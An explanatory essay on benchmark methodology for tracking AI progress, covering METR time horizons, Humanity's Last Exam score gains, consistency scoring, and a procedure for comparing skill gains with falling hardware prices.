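In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in its update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At 40 hours a week, the horizon has grown about 72,000-fold since GPT-2, or about 16 doublings in roughly seven and a half years.

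The update also showed how much the choice of tasks matters. The fast doubling applies to tasks with answers that a program can check. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

#### Is ten times the time ten times the skill?

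A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months can't be compared with chip performance per dollar, which doubles every 1.7 years, without a conversion like the one Elo points needed. Even on METR's own scale, a doubling of human time doesn't represent the same gain in skill everywhere. The gap between the two rates therefore doesn't show that skill is rising almost six times as fast as chip performance per dollar.

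*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) used results from 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of the time humans needed over most of the range, but was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A small gain in ability could therefore raise a system's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, while the next tenfold rise, to 5 hours, required a much larger gain. A curve that allowed for this flat stretch predicted success on unseen groups of tasks better than METR's straight line.

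They also plotted the systems' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes, and the result nearly matched METR's chart. The chart may therefore track ability well even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

The human times are uncertain too, because METR's average leaves out people who failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that counting failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a consistent error as large as the difference between workers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that changes all task times by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR used more skilled people for harder tasks, which would change the slope.

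METR's horizons probably greatly overstate the length of ordinary work tasks that AI can complete. METR's tasks are self-contained, and its workers had no more background knowledge than a new contractor would. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation of METR's chart with figures from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one OpenAI found in its own research work, and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap may come from the extrapolation itself, but work inside a company is also less tidy than a benchmark.

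METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less reliable data to estimate horizons for other skills, such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. In video understanding, how long a task takes a human hardly predicted whether an AI would succeed, so a horizon there means little.

Kelly and colleagues found an even worse mismatch between human and machine difficulty. Across 19 kinds of simple question, models tended to do worse on the kinds that people did better on, with a correlation of −0.64. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects in pictures, which people found easy. Human performance is therefore a useful unit only for skills where the tasks that are harder for people are also harder for machines.

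### Humanity's Last Exam, from 8% to 74%

Even a single test can fail to give a consistent trend over two years. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. When Phan and colleagues published it in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, with tools.

In log-odds, the scores are

January 2025: ln(0.08 / 0.92) = −2.44

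November 2026: ln(0.742 / 0.258) = 1.06

The gain of 3.50 means the odds of a correct answer rose 33-fold in 22 months. At the recent rate, the computing a dollar buys about doubled over the same period.

But the new model could use tools, which usually include web search and the ability to run code, while the 2025 models answered from memory and reasoning alone. Part of the 3.50 therefore comes from access to tools. How large a part depends on what the new model would score without them. The scores in the first column are invented to show the effect.

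| If the new model scored this without tools | Gain in log-odds | Share of the 3.50 due to tools |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.29 | 6% |
| 60% | 2.85 | 19% |
| 50% | 2.44 | 30% |

Web search also makes contamination harder to rule out, because a model not trained on the answers may still find them online during the test.

The starting point is also suspect, because the exam's makers rejected questions that leading models of the time could already answer, which lowered the first scores. Any later model would have gained something just by having different weaknesses from the models used to choose the questions. Errors in the answer key instead make the gain look smaller, because they hold down the best scores. If a tenth of the answers were wrong, so that a perfect model would score 90%, the gain measured against that ceiling would be 3.87.

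The progress is clear despite these problems, since a rise from 8% to even 50% would be very large. But the estimated rate of progress, which is what we compare with hardware, could easily be wrong by a third.

### Right once, or right every time

The number of attempts can also change without anyone noticing. *Humanity's First Exam* asks questions that most people can answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 136 families of four closely related questions, and Kelly and colleagues had each model answer every question six times.

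They calculated the chance that a single answer is right, the chance that at least one of 16 answers to a family of questions (four per question) is right, and the chance that all 16 are right. Occasional errors lower the last measure sharply. If a model answers one question correctly in five of six attempts, its average is 83%, but the chance that four attempts drawn from the six are all correct is only a third.

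| | One answer | At least one of 16 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The three models look the same on the best-case measure, where the test is saturated, but they are far apart on the strictest measure, where even the best model has room to improve. Researchers can therefore keep using an old test by measuring consistency, provided they can still run the old systems on it. Switching measures partway through would ruin the trend, because if early models were scored on single answers and later ones on the best of 16, scores would jump even if skill had not changed.

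These questions have the same fault as the harder exam. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several leading models from the first half of 2026 had got it wrong. The questions therefore probably make models of that generation look less reliable than they are on ordinary easy questions.

The results also depend on how much computing a model uses to answer. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at greater length, its all-16 score rose from 63% to 81%. Nearly all the improvement came from mathematical and rule-following questions, where the score rose from 55% to 98%. On visual questions it rose only from 67% to 70%, so an average of the two would misrepresent how much the extra computing helped with either.

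### A procedure for comparing a skill with hardware prices

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether progress in transcribing telephone calls has followed the falling price of computing. The problems above suggest how to find out.

1. Fix the skill before collecting scores. That means choosing the type of call, the rule for counting errors, the tools a system may use and the number of attempts. Some of the recordings should stay private, and a system should transcribe each one several times if its output varies.

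2. Choose the scale in advance, and write down what would count against the claim. The choice can reverse the conclusion, as it did for Sarah Constantin's image recognition scores. For transcription, the logarithm of the error rate is a reasonable choice. Computing on ordinary processors got cheaper about twice as fast from 2000 to 2005 as in the following decade, so if the pace claim is right, the logarithm of the error should have fallen about twice as fast too.

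3. Keep several anchors with different weaknesses. Old programs, with the software needed to run them, should take every new version of the test, as ELIZA has done for conversation. Before a test is retired, at least a handful of systems that score between about 10% and 90% on both should take the old test and its replacement.

4. Record the compute and the spending for every result. Training and inference need separate entries, along with the hardware, the amount of training data and the date. Without spending, a bigger budget looks like cheaper hardware. Without compute, a better method does.

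5. Match the price series to the hardware that the systems really used, which means switching from ordinary processors to GPUs when the developers did. Then compare changes in skill with changes in compute and price, and run a few of the anchors with more and less compute, as in a swap experiment.

6. Report the uncertainty of the whole chain. The researcher can repeat the analysis with different samples of recordings, with each linking system left out in turn, and with a second scale, then publish the full range of rates. If leaving out one system changes the answer, the trend depends on that system, and readers need to know which one it was.
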